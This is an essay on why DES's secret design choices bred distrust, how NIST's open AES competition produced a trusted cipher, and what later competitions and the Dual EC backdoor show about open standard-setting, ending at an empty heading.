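# The open AES competition after DES, and its use as a model for AI standards

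## What was secret about DES, and were its critics right?

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the first encryption method that the US government published for unclassified use. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, issued it in 1977, and banks and federal offices relied on it for more than two decades. NBS published the whole method but not the reasons for its design choices, because the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the designers to keep them secret, and several outside experts came to suspect a deliberate weakness. NIST chose the successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through an open international competition from 1997 to 2000, which some people now propose as a model for setting AI testing standards. Much of the competition's appeal comes from the contrast with DES. Critics of DES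 made separate charges about its key length and its lookup tables, and the record supports only the charge about key length.

DES is a block cipher, which scrambles data in fixed-size blocks using a secret key, so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. It uses 64-bit blocks and a 56-bit key, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The procedure can be public as long as the key stays secret. An attacker who finds no flaw in the procedure can still try every possible key until one works, which is called brute-force search. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the key length limits how strong a cipher can be, however well it is designed.

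A federal standard is primarily a rule for government purchasing. The Brooks Act of 1965 authorized NBS to recommend such standards for data processing, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Private firms could ignore DES, but they were drawn to a stable, certified method. By 1986, the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

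NBS could not judge a cipher alone and had few people to ask. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) reprints a background paper in which NBS counted fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA, about 35 of them at universities. So NBS went to the NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications (Associated Press, *NSA has long role as top US locksmith, lock picker*, 2013). A strong public cipher helps the NSA protect communications but makes its codebreaking harder, since foreigners can use the cipher too.

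### The making of DES

In 1971, before the government's call, the London bank Lloyds asked IBM how to secure the traffic from a cash-dispensing terminal, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998). The NSA wrote this top-secret history for its own staff and released part of it in 2007. IBM already had a family of ciphers named Lucifer, the work of its researcher Horst Feistel, and it set up a group under Walter Tuchman to develop them for banking.

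NBS invited the public to submit ciphers in May 1973 and received none that met its criteria. According to Johnson, the NSA then began work on its own cipher, until a deputy director learned what Tuchman was doing. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the Lucifer modification. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* reports a slightly different account from Dickie George, an NSA official who had sat on one of the evaluation teams. George said at a 2011 conference that the agency decided early on not to submit a candidate because "there wouldn't be a lot of trust" in one. Both accounts could be true if the NSA started a design and dropped it. When NBS repeated its call in August 1974, IBM submitted the cipher that became DES.

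NBS published the cipher for comment in March 1975, held two workshops on it in 1976, approved it that November and issued it as a standard in January 1977. Any manufacturer could build a working device from the published text, but some of the principles behind the design were kept secret. At the second workshop, 42 people from government, industry and universities spent two days on the design. Tuchman told them that IBM had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", had discovered this when it sought export approval, and had agreed at the NSA's request not to divulge them. IBM had also spent 17 man-years attacking its own cipher without finding a shortcut, but the details of those attacks were classified too.

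The workshop's chairman, Julian Bigelow, thought the design principles didn't matter because the cipher itself was fully specified. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to build the device, but John Scantlin's company, Lexar, wanted to use it to protect large money transfers. Lexar understood "how the algorithm works, but not why it works", Scantlin said, and grew more uneasy as its own analysis progressed.

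### The key length

The National Research Council notes that IBM's original version had a 128-bit key. Martin Hellman of Stanford, who with Whitfield Diffie had become the standard's best-known critic, told the workshop that, according to his information, the NSA had set the size of the DES key. Tuchman replied that IBM alone was responsible for the cipher.

According to Johnson, the NSA argued internally about whether to help NBS at all. One side held that in the long run a country gains more from securing its own communications than from reading the enemy's. Once the agency decided to take part, the debate turned to "minimizing the damage". A single influential cipher might drive out its competitors and leave the NSA with fewer systems to worry about. Censors blacked out part of the next passage in the 2007 release, leaving only the end, which mentions a compromise on a 56-bit key. The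 National Security Archive (2008), a non-governmental collection of declassified documents, posted a copy with different deletions that shows the missing text. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against all attacks except brute-force search, while trying to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48.

Simple arithmetic shows what was at stake in that bargaining. Take a machine that tests 10¹² keys a second:

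| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 213 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10¹⁹ years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through, so the expected times are half of these. Each eight bits added to the key multiplies the work by 256.

The speed in that example is close to what Diffie and Hellman proposed. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1991) summarizes their proposal as a $20 million parallel machine that would search all the DES keys in one day, at a cost of $5,000 per key found. Hellman also argued that the price of computation fell tenfold every five years, which would bring the machine's price down to $200,000 within a decade.

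Estimates of what it would take to search for a DES key varied widely. NBS devoted its first workshop, in August 1976, to the hardware question, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) lists the estimates. NBS officials estimated that a search on their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought that special equipment costing $10 to $12 million would take two to ten years to build and could then finish a search in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that a $72 million machine could be built by 1990 and would need only a day. (Branstad and colleagues give $72 million as the minimum cost of such a machine.) A month after the workshop, Tuchman's personal estimate was about $200 million, with delivery no earlier than 1981 and a low probability of success, and he did not believe that anyone would try.

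The second workshop ended with a rough consensus that 56 bits was enough for business use but that 64 would have been better. The mathematicians there called 48 bits unacceptable as the basis of a standard. So even an audience that on the whole recommended adopting DES would have rejected the 48 bits the NSA had wanted. There were practical arguments against a longer key. An NBS official reported that Motorola expected even a 10 percent increase in its chip's complexity to delay production by about two years, and that Collins Radio could not build its high-speed chip with a longer key. NBS promised to review the standard every five years. The critics answered that encrypted data would stay sensitive for longer than that, and that DES would be very hard to replace once everyone used it.

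Successful key searches settled the matter in the late 1990s. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine to find DES keys. According to NIST's retrospective, *Data Encryption Standard*, the machine cost about $130,000 and needed about 4.5 days on average to find a key. It took 56 hours in its demonstration. MIT CSAIL's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* puts the cost at $200,000, and *The Legacy of DES*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, puts it at $220,000. The figures may differ because some include labour.

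The $200,000 machine that Diffie and Hellman predicted arrived about twelve years late and was some nine times slower than they had described. But they were right that 56-bit keys would become too weak while people still depended on DES, which mattered more for a standard. The designers had expected DES to last about 15 years, and it was still a federal standard after 23. NIST concedes the point. The public record does not show whether the NSA itself read DES traffic by brute force, although Schneier writes that by the mid-1990s many people believed it could.

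### The S-boxes

The second charge, that DES contained a backdoor, was more serious. A short key leaves everyone facing the same known amount of work to break the cipher, but a backdoor, then called a "trap door", is a hidden weakness that lets those who know of it defeat the protection. Critics suspected the part of DES where one could most easily be hidden.

DES works in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and feeds the result through eight S-boxes, lookup tables that each turn six bits into four. All the other steps are linear, so without the S-boxes an attacker could write the cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them. The tables that NBS published were plainly not random. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs wanted random ones. His colleague Robert Morris thought well-designed tables had to be better than random ones, but was "shocked by the reluctance" to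 discuss the design. Another participant had found no weakness in the structure but thought it might resemble one that hid a trap door.

The tables turned out to guard against differential cryptanalysis, an attack the public did not know about until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute presented it in 1990. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives the simplest account of how the attack works, as well as the design criteria that IBM had kept secret for twenty years.

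The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a few known bits and gets the target machine to encrypt both. The machine combines each message with the same unknown key bits by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which yields 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a and b are the message bits and k the key bits, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The key cancels, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing either input.

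The output difference depends on the S-box's table. For a given input difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs, and each pair produces one of 16 output differences. If the table spread them evenly, each output difference would occur twice. Real tables are less even. In Coppersmith's example, from the first S-box of DES, the input difference 110100 can lead to only eight of the 16 output differences, and one of these, 0010, results from eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who predicts 0010 is therefore right one time in four. The attacker chains such predictions from round to round, multiplying their probabilities, and encrypts enough pairs of messages for some of them to follow the predictions to the end. A pair whose outputs differ as predicted reveals information about the key.

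A designer who knows this will try to make every bet unlikely to succeed. IBM's criterion S-7 required that, for any nonzero input difference, no more than eight of the 32 pairs produce the same output difference. No single S-box can then give the attacker better odds than one in four, which are the odds in the example above. Most of the other criteria make differences spread, so any path must pass through many S-boxes, on average at least 1.6 per round. The attacker can avoid betting on a few rounds at the start and end, which leaves about twelve. Those twelve rounds involve at least about 19 S-boxes, so the odds of winning every bet are no better than about (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion.

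Biham and Shamir's results show the effect. They recovered the key of an eight-round version of DES in under two minutes on a personal computer, and they could beat brute-force search against any version with up to 15 rounds. Against the full 16 rounds, their method took about 2⁵⁸ steps, more than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys. Their later, improved attack needs the target machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith reasonably calls infeasible. Ciphers from designers who did not know the attack fared much worse. One was FEAL, a Japanese cipher of the 1980s that its creators had described as better than DES in several respects. A researcher broke its first version with between 100 and 10,000 chosen encryptions, using some of the same ideas.

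Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, disclosed in 1994 that the IBM team knew of the attack by 1974. After talks with the NSA, IBM stayed silent because publishing the design criteria would have revealed the attack. It worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. By his account, the secrecy concealed "hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses". Coppersmith was defending his own design, as he acknowledges in a disclaimer, but Biham and Shamir's work independently supports his claim. Working from the published tables, they had already remarked on the crucial role of the unpublished design rules.

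It is less clear who deserves the credit. George said in 2011 that the NSA "had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough, but Tuchman had insisted in 1976 that the published cipher was exactly what IBM submitted. Both can be true, since IBM made its changes on the NSA's advice before submitting the cipher, though Tuchman's listeners were unlikely to learn that from his answer. Resistance to one secret attack does not prove that a cipher has no other flaw. The better evidence against a backdoor is that a generation of researchers made their careers attacking DES and nobody has found one.

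### The Senate inquiry

Late in 1977, while the criteria were still secret, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began investigating the allegations. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, NBS and IBM as well as outside scientists, and read more than 200 pages of documents. In April 1978 the committee reported that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". It found that IBM had invented the cipher and made all the pertinent decisions. The NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, and had certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the result was free of statistical or mathematical weaknesses. The overwhelming majority of the scientists consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

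One detail in the summary is wrong. It places the second workshop in September 1977, but Branstad and colleagues give the dates as September 21–22, 1976, and their participants were still debating a proposed standard. NBS brought out its report of the meeting in September 1977, which probably explains the error. (NIST also puts both workshops in 1976, though it has a slip of its own, dating the standard to November 23, 1977, apparently for 1976.)

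Johnson calls the outcome a "clean bill of health" that "hardly quieted the academic uproar", and blames the timing. Congress had just spent two years exposing abuses by the intelligence agencies, and the public was not inclined to believe the NSA. The timing surely mattered, but the committee also gave the critics little reassurance. It published four pages and kept the study behind them classified. It said it could not settle the scientific argument over how long a brute-force search would take. It confirmed that the NSA had argued for the shorter key, which was half of what the critics had alleged, and it asked them to accept its conclusion about the S-boxes without seeing the basis for it.

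More technical detail would not have been enough either, unless it included the attack. Lexar had worked out several of the S-box criteria by studying the tables, including the rule that changing one input bit must change at least two output bits. The NSA confirmed that rule in written comments in June 1977, which NBS printed. So part of what Coppersmith disclosed in 1994 had been public for seventeen years. It had not reassured the critics, because a table would show unexplained structure whether it was built to block a secret attack or to allow one. Either way, the designers could have said that the structure made the cipher stronger and that they could not explain how. The critics also knew, or strongly suspected, that the agency vouching for the tables had wanted a weaker key. They were right about the key but wrong about the S-boxes, and they had no way to find out until Biham and Shamir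 rediscovered the attack, thirteen years after NBS issued the standard.

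## How did the AES competition work, and why was its result trusted?

By the mid-1990s NIST needed a new cipher, but it was in a poor position to ask people to accept one. Faster computers were making DES easier to break, and when NIST renewed DES in 1993, it warned that it might replace the cipher at the next review in 1998. The stopgap was Triple DES, which runs DES three times on every block with two or three different keys. This makes brute-force search vastly harder, but encryption takes about three times as long, and the blocks are still only 64 bits, which was becoming a weakness too.

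The government had already tried a different approach, which went badly. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant device containing a classified cipher called Skipjack with an 80-bit key. Under a system called key escrow, officials with a court order could recover a user's key and read intercepted messages. Smid (2021), who was responsible for the AES work at NIST, describes the episode in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. Because outsiders could not inspect Skipjack, the government asked five experts to examine it, including Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They found no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a shortcut, but this changed few minds. Some critics thought that escrow weakened any system it was part of, and manufacturers doubted that foreigners would buy such products. In 1994 Matt Blaze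 of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a security failure in the escrow protocol. When the government finally published Skipjack in 1998, it looked like a strong cipher for its key length, so the panel seems to have been right. Secrecy had reduced public confidence in a sound design, as it had with the S-boxes of DES.

NIST could not force anyone to adopt a new cipher. Even federal agencies could waive its standards at the time, and private firms could use existing ciphers such as IDEA, Blowfish and RC5. NIST still had few cryptographers and generally relied on the NSA, but the outside field had grown enormously since the DES workshops and now had university courses and annual conferences. NIST decided to let outside cryptographers design the cipher and try to break it. "We worked really hard to consider the public perception," the NIST mathematician James Foti says in Route Fifty's *NIST goes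 public to keep federal secrets* (2001).

### From the rules to five finalists

On January 2, 1997, NIST announced the project and published draft requirements for comment. At a workshop that April, 73 participants reviewed them and concluded that 128-bit and 256-bit keys should be mandatory. An open meeting thus settled the key length, which the NSA had bargained over in private for DES. Few academic cryptographers came because government workshops were usually outside their interests and travel budgets, so NIST scheduled its later meetings next to conferences they already attended.

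The formal call followed on September 12. According to NIST's *AES Development*, it asked for a block cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, available worldwide without royalties. (Berson (2020), in *The AES Project*, mistakenly gives the block length as 256 bits, a size that the April workshop had discussed but the call did not require.) Each team had to supply a written specification, working code, an analysis of how its cipher resisted known attacks, and a statement of any relevant patents. NIST said it would judge security first, then "cost" (which included speed and memory), and then qualities such as flexibility and simplicity. It had no money for outside research, so it offered designers the honour of winning and everyone else good material for papers.

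The written submissions also addressed the fear of hidden trap doors, which people had long suspected in DES. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) summarize the teams' answers in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. The designers of Rijndael gave the formula behind their S-box and said that anyone who still suspected a trap door could replace the S-box. The Serpent team derived its S-boxes from those of DES by a fixed procedure. RC6 had no S-boxes. A designer who must show where the numbers came from has much less room to choose them for a secret purpose, though this does not prove that a cipher has no hidden weakness.

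NIST received 21 packages, six of which were incomplete. The remaining 15 candidates came from 12 countries, and their designers presented them in August 1998 to about 200 cryptographers in Ventura, California. One candidate, MAGENTA, came from the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom. Berson recounts that Richard Schroeppel, an audience member who had entered a rival cipher called HPC, broke MAGENTA during its presentation. The incident shows that the format worked at low cost because unpaid competitors were often the people best able to find a flaw in a candidate.

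By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 candidates. At the end of the conference, 104 attendees filled in a form saying which candidates should go forward. Schroeppel's HPC got one vote in favour and 78 against. Smid says that NIST treated the poll as unofficial, but the five finalists it named in August were the poll's top five. Serpent, in fifth place, had 45 more votes for than against, compared with 14 more for the next candidate. NIST published its reasons in *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999).

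The table combines the Rome votes reported by Smid with the assessments Nechvatal and colleagues published at the end of the competition. Like DES, each cipher works in rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds.

| Finalist | Entered by | Rome poll, for–against | Most rounds attacked, any key length | NIST's view of security margin | Software speed grade (1 is best) |
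|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, Belgium | 77–1 | 9 of 14 | adequate | 1 |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories, US | 79–6 | 15 of 20 | adequate | 1 |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and colleagues, US | 64–3 | 6 of 16 | high | 2 |
| MARS | IBM, US | 58–6 | 11 of 16 core rounds | high | 2 |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen; UK, Israel, Norway | 52–7 | 9 of 32 | high | 3 |

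### Why Rijndael beat Serpent

Rijndael treats the 128-bit block as an array of 16 bytes. In each round it replaces every byte using the S-box, shifts the rows of the array, mixes the columns, and combines the result with part of the key. It uses 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for a 192-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key, and the last round skips the column mixing.

The third conference, in New York in April 2000, drew 230 people and produced no clear winner. In a show of hands, the vast majority of attendees wanted NIST to pick a single cipher. Picking several would have given users a fallback if someone broke one, but manufacturers expected to have to build in all of them. A panel then asked each finalist's representative which cipher they would favour apart from their own. Rijmen, who represented Rijndael, chose RC6, and the other four chose Rijndael on condition that it ran for at least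 18 rounds.

The rivals had endorsed Rijndael on the condition that it use eighteen rounds instead of ten with a 128-bit key. Running time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, so this would have made it take about 80 percent longer. Rijmen saw no need for the extra rounds. NIST also declined to add them, partly because commenters disagreed about which ciphers needed more rounds and how many to add, and partly because a change would have invalidated much of the performance testing.

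NIST received 136 sets of public comments in this round. Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000) were still arguing for Twofish on the closing day, in *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection*. Nobody had broken a complete version of any finalist, so NIST compared their security margins, roughly the number of rounds each had beyond those that could be attacked. With 128-bit keys, researchers had attacked 7 of Rijndael's 10 rounds and 6 of Serpent's 32, so Serpent looks far safer by this measure.

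Nechvatal and colleagues give good reasons not to rely too heavily on the count. A round of one cipher may do more than a round of another. A simple cipher may look worse only because more people attack it in the time available. Many of the attacks were also far from practical. The one on seven rounds of Rijndael needed nearly the entire codebook, a list of every possible block with its encryption, which would already let an attacker decrypt almost any block without the key.

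Serpent's 32 rounds also made it slow. NIST graded software speed on six kinds of platform, and Serpent got the lowest grade on all six, while Rijndael got the top grade on four. In a smart-card study, Rijndael needed 66 bytes of working memory, compared with Serpent's 164, and finished in about a sixth of the time. Serpent did much better in dedicated hardware, where it was the fastest finalist in some modes of use. NIST also rated both ciphers among the easiest to defend against attacks that measure a device's timing or power use, but later attacks on AES software undercut that judgement.

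NIST considered scoring the five finalists numerically but decided against it because many of the criteria were subjective, the public had not agreed on weights, and a formula invented at the last minute would have looked unfair. NIST's team made an overall judgement instead, concluding that all five had adequate security, that any of them could serve as the standard, and that Rijndael had the best combination of security, speed and flexibility.

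This argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on whether Rijndael's security is "adequate". If it is, Serpent's extra margin adds little and its slowness is a real disadvantage. NIST conceded, though, that judging the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork". Someone more worried about the next thirty years of attacks could have picked Serpent on the same evidence. Unlike with DES, anyone could see this, because NIST published the evidence and its reasons on October 2, 2000, the day it announced the choice. It released a draft standard for comment in February 2001 and issued the final version, FIPS 197, on November 26.

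### The NSA's part

The NSA did not enter a cipher. Some of its staff badly wanted to, according to Berson, but its leaders refused because the agency was going to advise NIST on the other entries. Smid says an NSA entry would have been awkward for NIST either way. If the NSA won, people abroad might think the competition was a sham, and if it lost, its staff might be angry and embarrassed.

The NSA was still involved throughout. NIST asked for its view before starting, and went ahead when the agency did not object. NSA engineers simulated all five finalists in hardware so that NIST could compare them on common assumptions. *Hardware Performance Simulations of Round 2 Advanced Encryption Standard Algorithms*, by Weeks, Bean and colleagues, describes their methods. One estimate puts the NSA's total contribution at 13 person-years of analysis.

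The rules could not solve one problem. If the NSA had told NIST that a candidate had a classified weakness, NIST would have had to drop the candidate without saying why or keep it knowing that it was flawed. This was plausible, since IBM and the NSA had kept a secret of this kind, differential cryptanalysis, when they made DES. Smid says that NIST and the NSA discussed the matter, found no good answer and hoped that it would not come up. It never did, so the process stayed open to the end, partly by luck.

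### Acceptance and use

Some of the best evidence that the result was trusted comes from people who lost the competition. Ronald Rivest, a founder of RSA Laboratories, called the adoption of Rijndael "a major milestone in the history of cryptography", although the remark appears in the winners' own book, where praise is expected. Niels Ferguson of the Twofish team later wrote, with co-authors, that AES was "the shining example of how to standardize security systems".

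The NSA's endorsement is stronger evidence that AES was secure, because the US government would use the cipher to protect its own secrets. In June 2003 the agency approved AES for classified information, with any key length allowed up to Secret and 192-bit or 256-bit keys required for Top Secret. It reserved the right to review each product. NIST had intended AES, like DES, only for unclassified data. If the NSA had known of a flaw in AES, approving it would have put those secrets at risk from any other country that found the flaw.

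Standards bodies adopted AES sooner than ordinary users did. They chose it for Wi-Fi and secure internet connections, and by 2021 NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,770 implementations, compared with fewer than 700 for DES. A survey for *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) found that private organizations' data centres first adopted AES in 2010 on average and finished around 2014. Replacing working equipment is expensive, so the delay need not mean distrust. Adoption is also imperfect evidence of trust, because a 2002 law stopped federal agencies from waiving security standards, and firms that wanted to sell to them needed validated products.

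The same study is the source of a much-repeated figure, that AES produced about $250 billion in economic benefits. NIST commissioned it. The researchers asked users and makers of encryption what extra costs they would have faced without AES, such as slower processing, incompatible systems and more data breaches. They got 169 responses, of which 74 had enough numbers to use directly. They then built up the total in three steps:

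- The 74 respondents' benefits, with past years compounded at 7 percent, come to about $3.6 billion in 2017 terms.
- A statistical model filled in the other 95 from their industry and type of organization, which raised the total to $8.9 billion.
- The researchers scaled this up to seven sectors of the US economy in proportion to employment, which gave $250.6 billion.

So less than 2 percent of the headline figure comes directly from what people reported. The last step is the least reliable. Thirteen respondents in health care, whose organizations employed 0.45 percent of that sector's workers, estimated benefits of $555 million. Dividing those benefits by that share gives $124 billion, or half of the national total. This assumes that the rest of the sector gained as much per worker as the few organizations that answered a long survey about encryption. The researchers recruited many respondents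 through security associations, so these organizations probably depended on encryption more than most.

NIST presented the $250 billion as a minimum, since the study left out sectors with fewer than ten respondents. In Schneier (2018), *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit*, the Twofish designer wrote that he had "no idea how to even begin to assess the quality" of the study. LinuxSecurity's *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* reproduces a later comment doubting that the benefits run to billions at all, because cryptographers would have come up with alternatives. The survey gives this objection limited support. Of those who answered the question, 19 percent thought that industry would have settled on another strong cipher, and 71 percent expected some kind of fragmented market.

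Even the cautious first step gives a return of roughly $29 for every dollar that NIST spent. But the study compares AES with having no AES, not with having a good cipher chosen in private, so it can't be used to estimate what the openness of the competition was worth.

### Which features produced the trust?

Berson, a former president of the main international association of cryptographers, credits the success of AES to four things: a clear vision of the result, explicit requirements, efforts to build trust among the participants, and an existing community. These are plausible, but they come from a single success in which all four were present. Comparing AES with DES and Skipjack helps to narrow the list.

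Unlike the processes behind DES and Skipjack, the AES competition had serious rivals, whose designers explained their choices and attacked one another's ciphers in public, and it ended in a decision with written reasons. This seems to me the most important reason the result was trusted, because it gave people grounds for confidence in the cipher that did not depend on trusting NIST or the NSA. Publishing requirements, inviting entries and taking comments cannot have been enough, because NBS did all of that for DES. Expert review was not enough either, at least when the government picked the experts and nobody else could check their work, as happened with Skipjack.

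The winners' nationality also made the result easier to trust. Smid recalls a rumour in Europe that NIST would choose IBM's MARS, because the company was American and had worked with the government on DES. Choosing a cipher by two Belgians over three American finalists was strong evidence against that suspicion, and Leech and colleagues think it eased adoption abroad. But a fair competition can't guarantee a foreign winner, and if MARS had been the best cipher, the same rules and care would probably have earned NIST less credit.

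The research community is the hardest part of the AES competition to copy. NIST could draft criteria and call for entries within a year, but it could not have created several hundred people able to break ciphers and willing to do it unpaid. That community took two decades to develop, and many of its members had learned to break ciphers by attacking DES.

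## Have open competitions kept later cryptographic standards safe?

AES was a single contest, and its success might have been luck. Since then NIST has run competitions for hash functions (which reduce a file to a short fingerprint), for ciphers that suit very small devices, and for methods that should withstand quantum computers. Nobody has published a practical attack on the design of any winner, but two losing candidates reached a late stage of judging before anyone found a serious flaw in them. The failure that most strengthened the case for competitions was in a standard that NIST had adopted without one.

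### Dual EC and other unexplained numbers

In 2006 NIST published Dual EC, a random-number generator. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC relies on an elliptic curve, which here is a very large set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding s copies of a point Q together gives another point, written sQ. Computing sQ is quick, but finding s from Q and sQ should be infeasible.

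The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It computes sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate.
2. It computes sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the new s.

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. The standard drops only 16 bits from each output, so that person can recover sQ from one output by testing at most 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying sQ by d then gives them the next secret number, from which they can predict everything the generator produces afterwards. Nobody else can use this backdoor, because finding d from P and Q is infeasible.

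The NSA supplied the points without publicly explaining how it had chosen them. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that the points could hide this trick. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 made the suspicion hard to dismiss. *Cryptographic Competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) quotes the leaked budget of an NSA programme that cost $250 million a year and aimed to "influence policies, standards and specifications for commercial public key technologies". The case is circumstantial because nobody outside the agency has produced d, but few cryptographers doubt it.

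NIST's outside advisory committee reviewed the affair in 2014 and blamed procedural weaknesses for the adoption of Dual EC. It wrote that it "strongly encourages standard development through open competitions, where appropriate". A competition probably would have stopped Dual EC. The NIST standard that included it also offered three other generators that were much faster and used no unexplained points, so judges picking the best of the four would have had little reason to choose Dual EC.

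The elliptic curves in a US signature standard adopted in 2000 raised similar suspicions. The NSA had derived them from "seed" numbers, again without explaining where the seeds came from. The derivation was supposed to show that nobody had picked the curves for a weakness. But as Bernstein recounts, a critic named Scott objected that if the NSA knew of a flaw in one curve in a million, it could have tried seeds until one produced a flawed curve.

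For years, outsiders had similar grounds to suspect the DES S-boxes, Dual EC and NIST's elliptic curves. The S-boxes turned out to be stronger than they looked, Dual EC contained a backdoor, and nobody has publicly shown a deliberate weakness in the curves. Competitions can at least make designers explain their choices, as the AES entrants had to. Bernstein organized a later competition, CAESAR, for ciphers that also detect tampering. It required every entrant to analyse how a weakness could be hidden in the design and to declare that there was none, though Bernstein concedes that an attacker could lie.

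### What reviewers can miss

AES has held up very well in the areas its evaluators examined most closely. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on the 128-bit version 200 to 800 times faster, but that the attack still covers only seven of the ten rounds, no more than in 2000. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks chosen by the attacker, which is infeasible in practice.

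The evaluators did much worse on software. Rijndael's designers and NIST both wrongly held that its table lookups were "not vulnerable to timing attacks". A processor keeps recently used data in a small fast memory called a cache, so a lookup takes less time when the entry is already there. In the first round, AES combines a message byte with a key byte by exclusive-or and uses the result as the position to look up. An attacker who knows the message and can infer the position from the timing can therefore work out part of the key. Bernstein demonstrated such an attack in 2005.

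Extra rounds would not have prevented this, because the lookup itself causes the leak. Choosing Serpent might have, because its designers built it to run on simple logical operations without tables. Many processors now have AES instructions that avoid the problem, but Bernstein notes that the leak still causes security failures.

Bernstein blames misses like these partly on a shortage of reviewers' time. A competition attracts the few people who can break ciphers, but it also gives them many new designs to study, so each design may get no more attention than it would have otherwise. Narrowing the field helps, but outsiders still had only nine months to comment after NIST named the five AES finalists. A group of European cryptographers warned at the time that the effort spent on all five was very limited compared with IBM's 17 man-years on DES.

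Bernstein also thinks that competitions reward speed too much. NIST criticized Serpent only for its performance, and the performance figures were unreliable. One test had Rijndael taking 1,276 processor cycles per block on a Pentium, while another team got 320 on the same kind of chip. Serpent's figure fell from 1,800 to 800 with better programming. NIST declined to list the fastest Serpent programs, partly because finding them had taken 1,000 hours of computer search, which is very little computation for a cipher that the whole world will use. Later designers learned from Serpent's defeat. Bernstein limited his own cipher, Salsa20, to 20 rounds because he feared that a larger security margin would get it rejected.

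Speed matters for security because people may leave a slow cipher switched off. Android exempted phones that ran AES slowly from its storage-encryption rule until 2019, when Google introduced a faster method. But pressure for speed can also lead to less conservative choices, as with the post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) with extra structure that makes them compact and fast. NIST put off FrodoKEM, a more conservative design without that structure, because of its performance, although Bernstein estimates that it needs only about a millisecond of computing on each side.

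In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack that exploits the extra structure. The attack is not a practical threat. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. But the group expects the attack to improve and strongly recommends standardizing more varied designs, "even at some cost in efficiency".

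Attacks can also arrive after the judges have gone home. Bernstein gives a simple way to think about this. Let p(M) be the probability that someone publicly breaks a new design within M months, and p(∞) the probability that someone ever does. If a competition lasts 36 months and picks at random among the survivors, the winner is breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers break 100 of 1,000 designs within three years and another 10 over the following twelve. Then at least 10 of the 900 designs that survived the first three years, or about 1.1 percent, were breakable all along. Cryptographers would never accept such odds of an attacker guessing a key. Picking the fastest survivor might be even riskier if fast designs tend to be weaker. Bernstein wants someone to collect real figures, but at least one competition has selected a breakable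 design. eSTREAM, a European competition, selected eight ciphers and dropped one, F-FCSR, five months later because researchers had broken it.

None of this makes private selection look better, and Bernstein doesn't claim that it does. He can think of "many more failures" among algorithms chosen without competitions, but he is counting from memory, and the difference could reflect a larger number of algorithms chosen that way. Still, the realistic alternative to a competition is usually a design that fewer people have tried to break, with no rival ready to replace it. Most of Bernstein's complaints are reasons to run competitions for longer and accept slower algorithms as winners.

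### SIKE and HAWK

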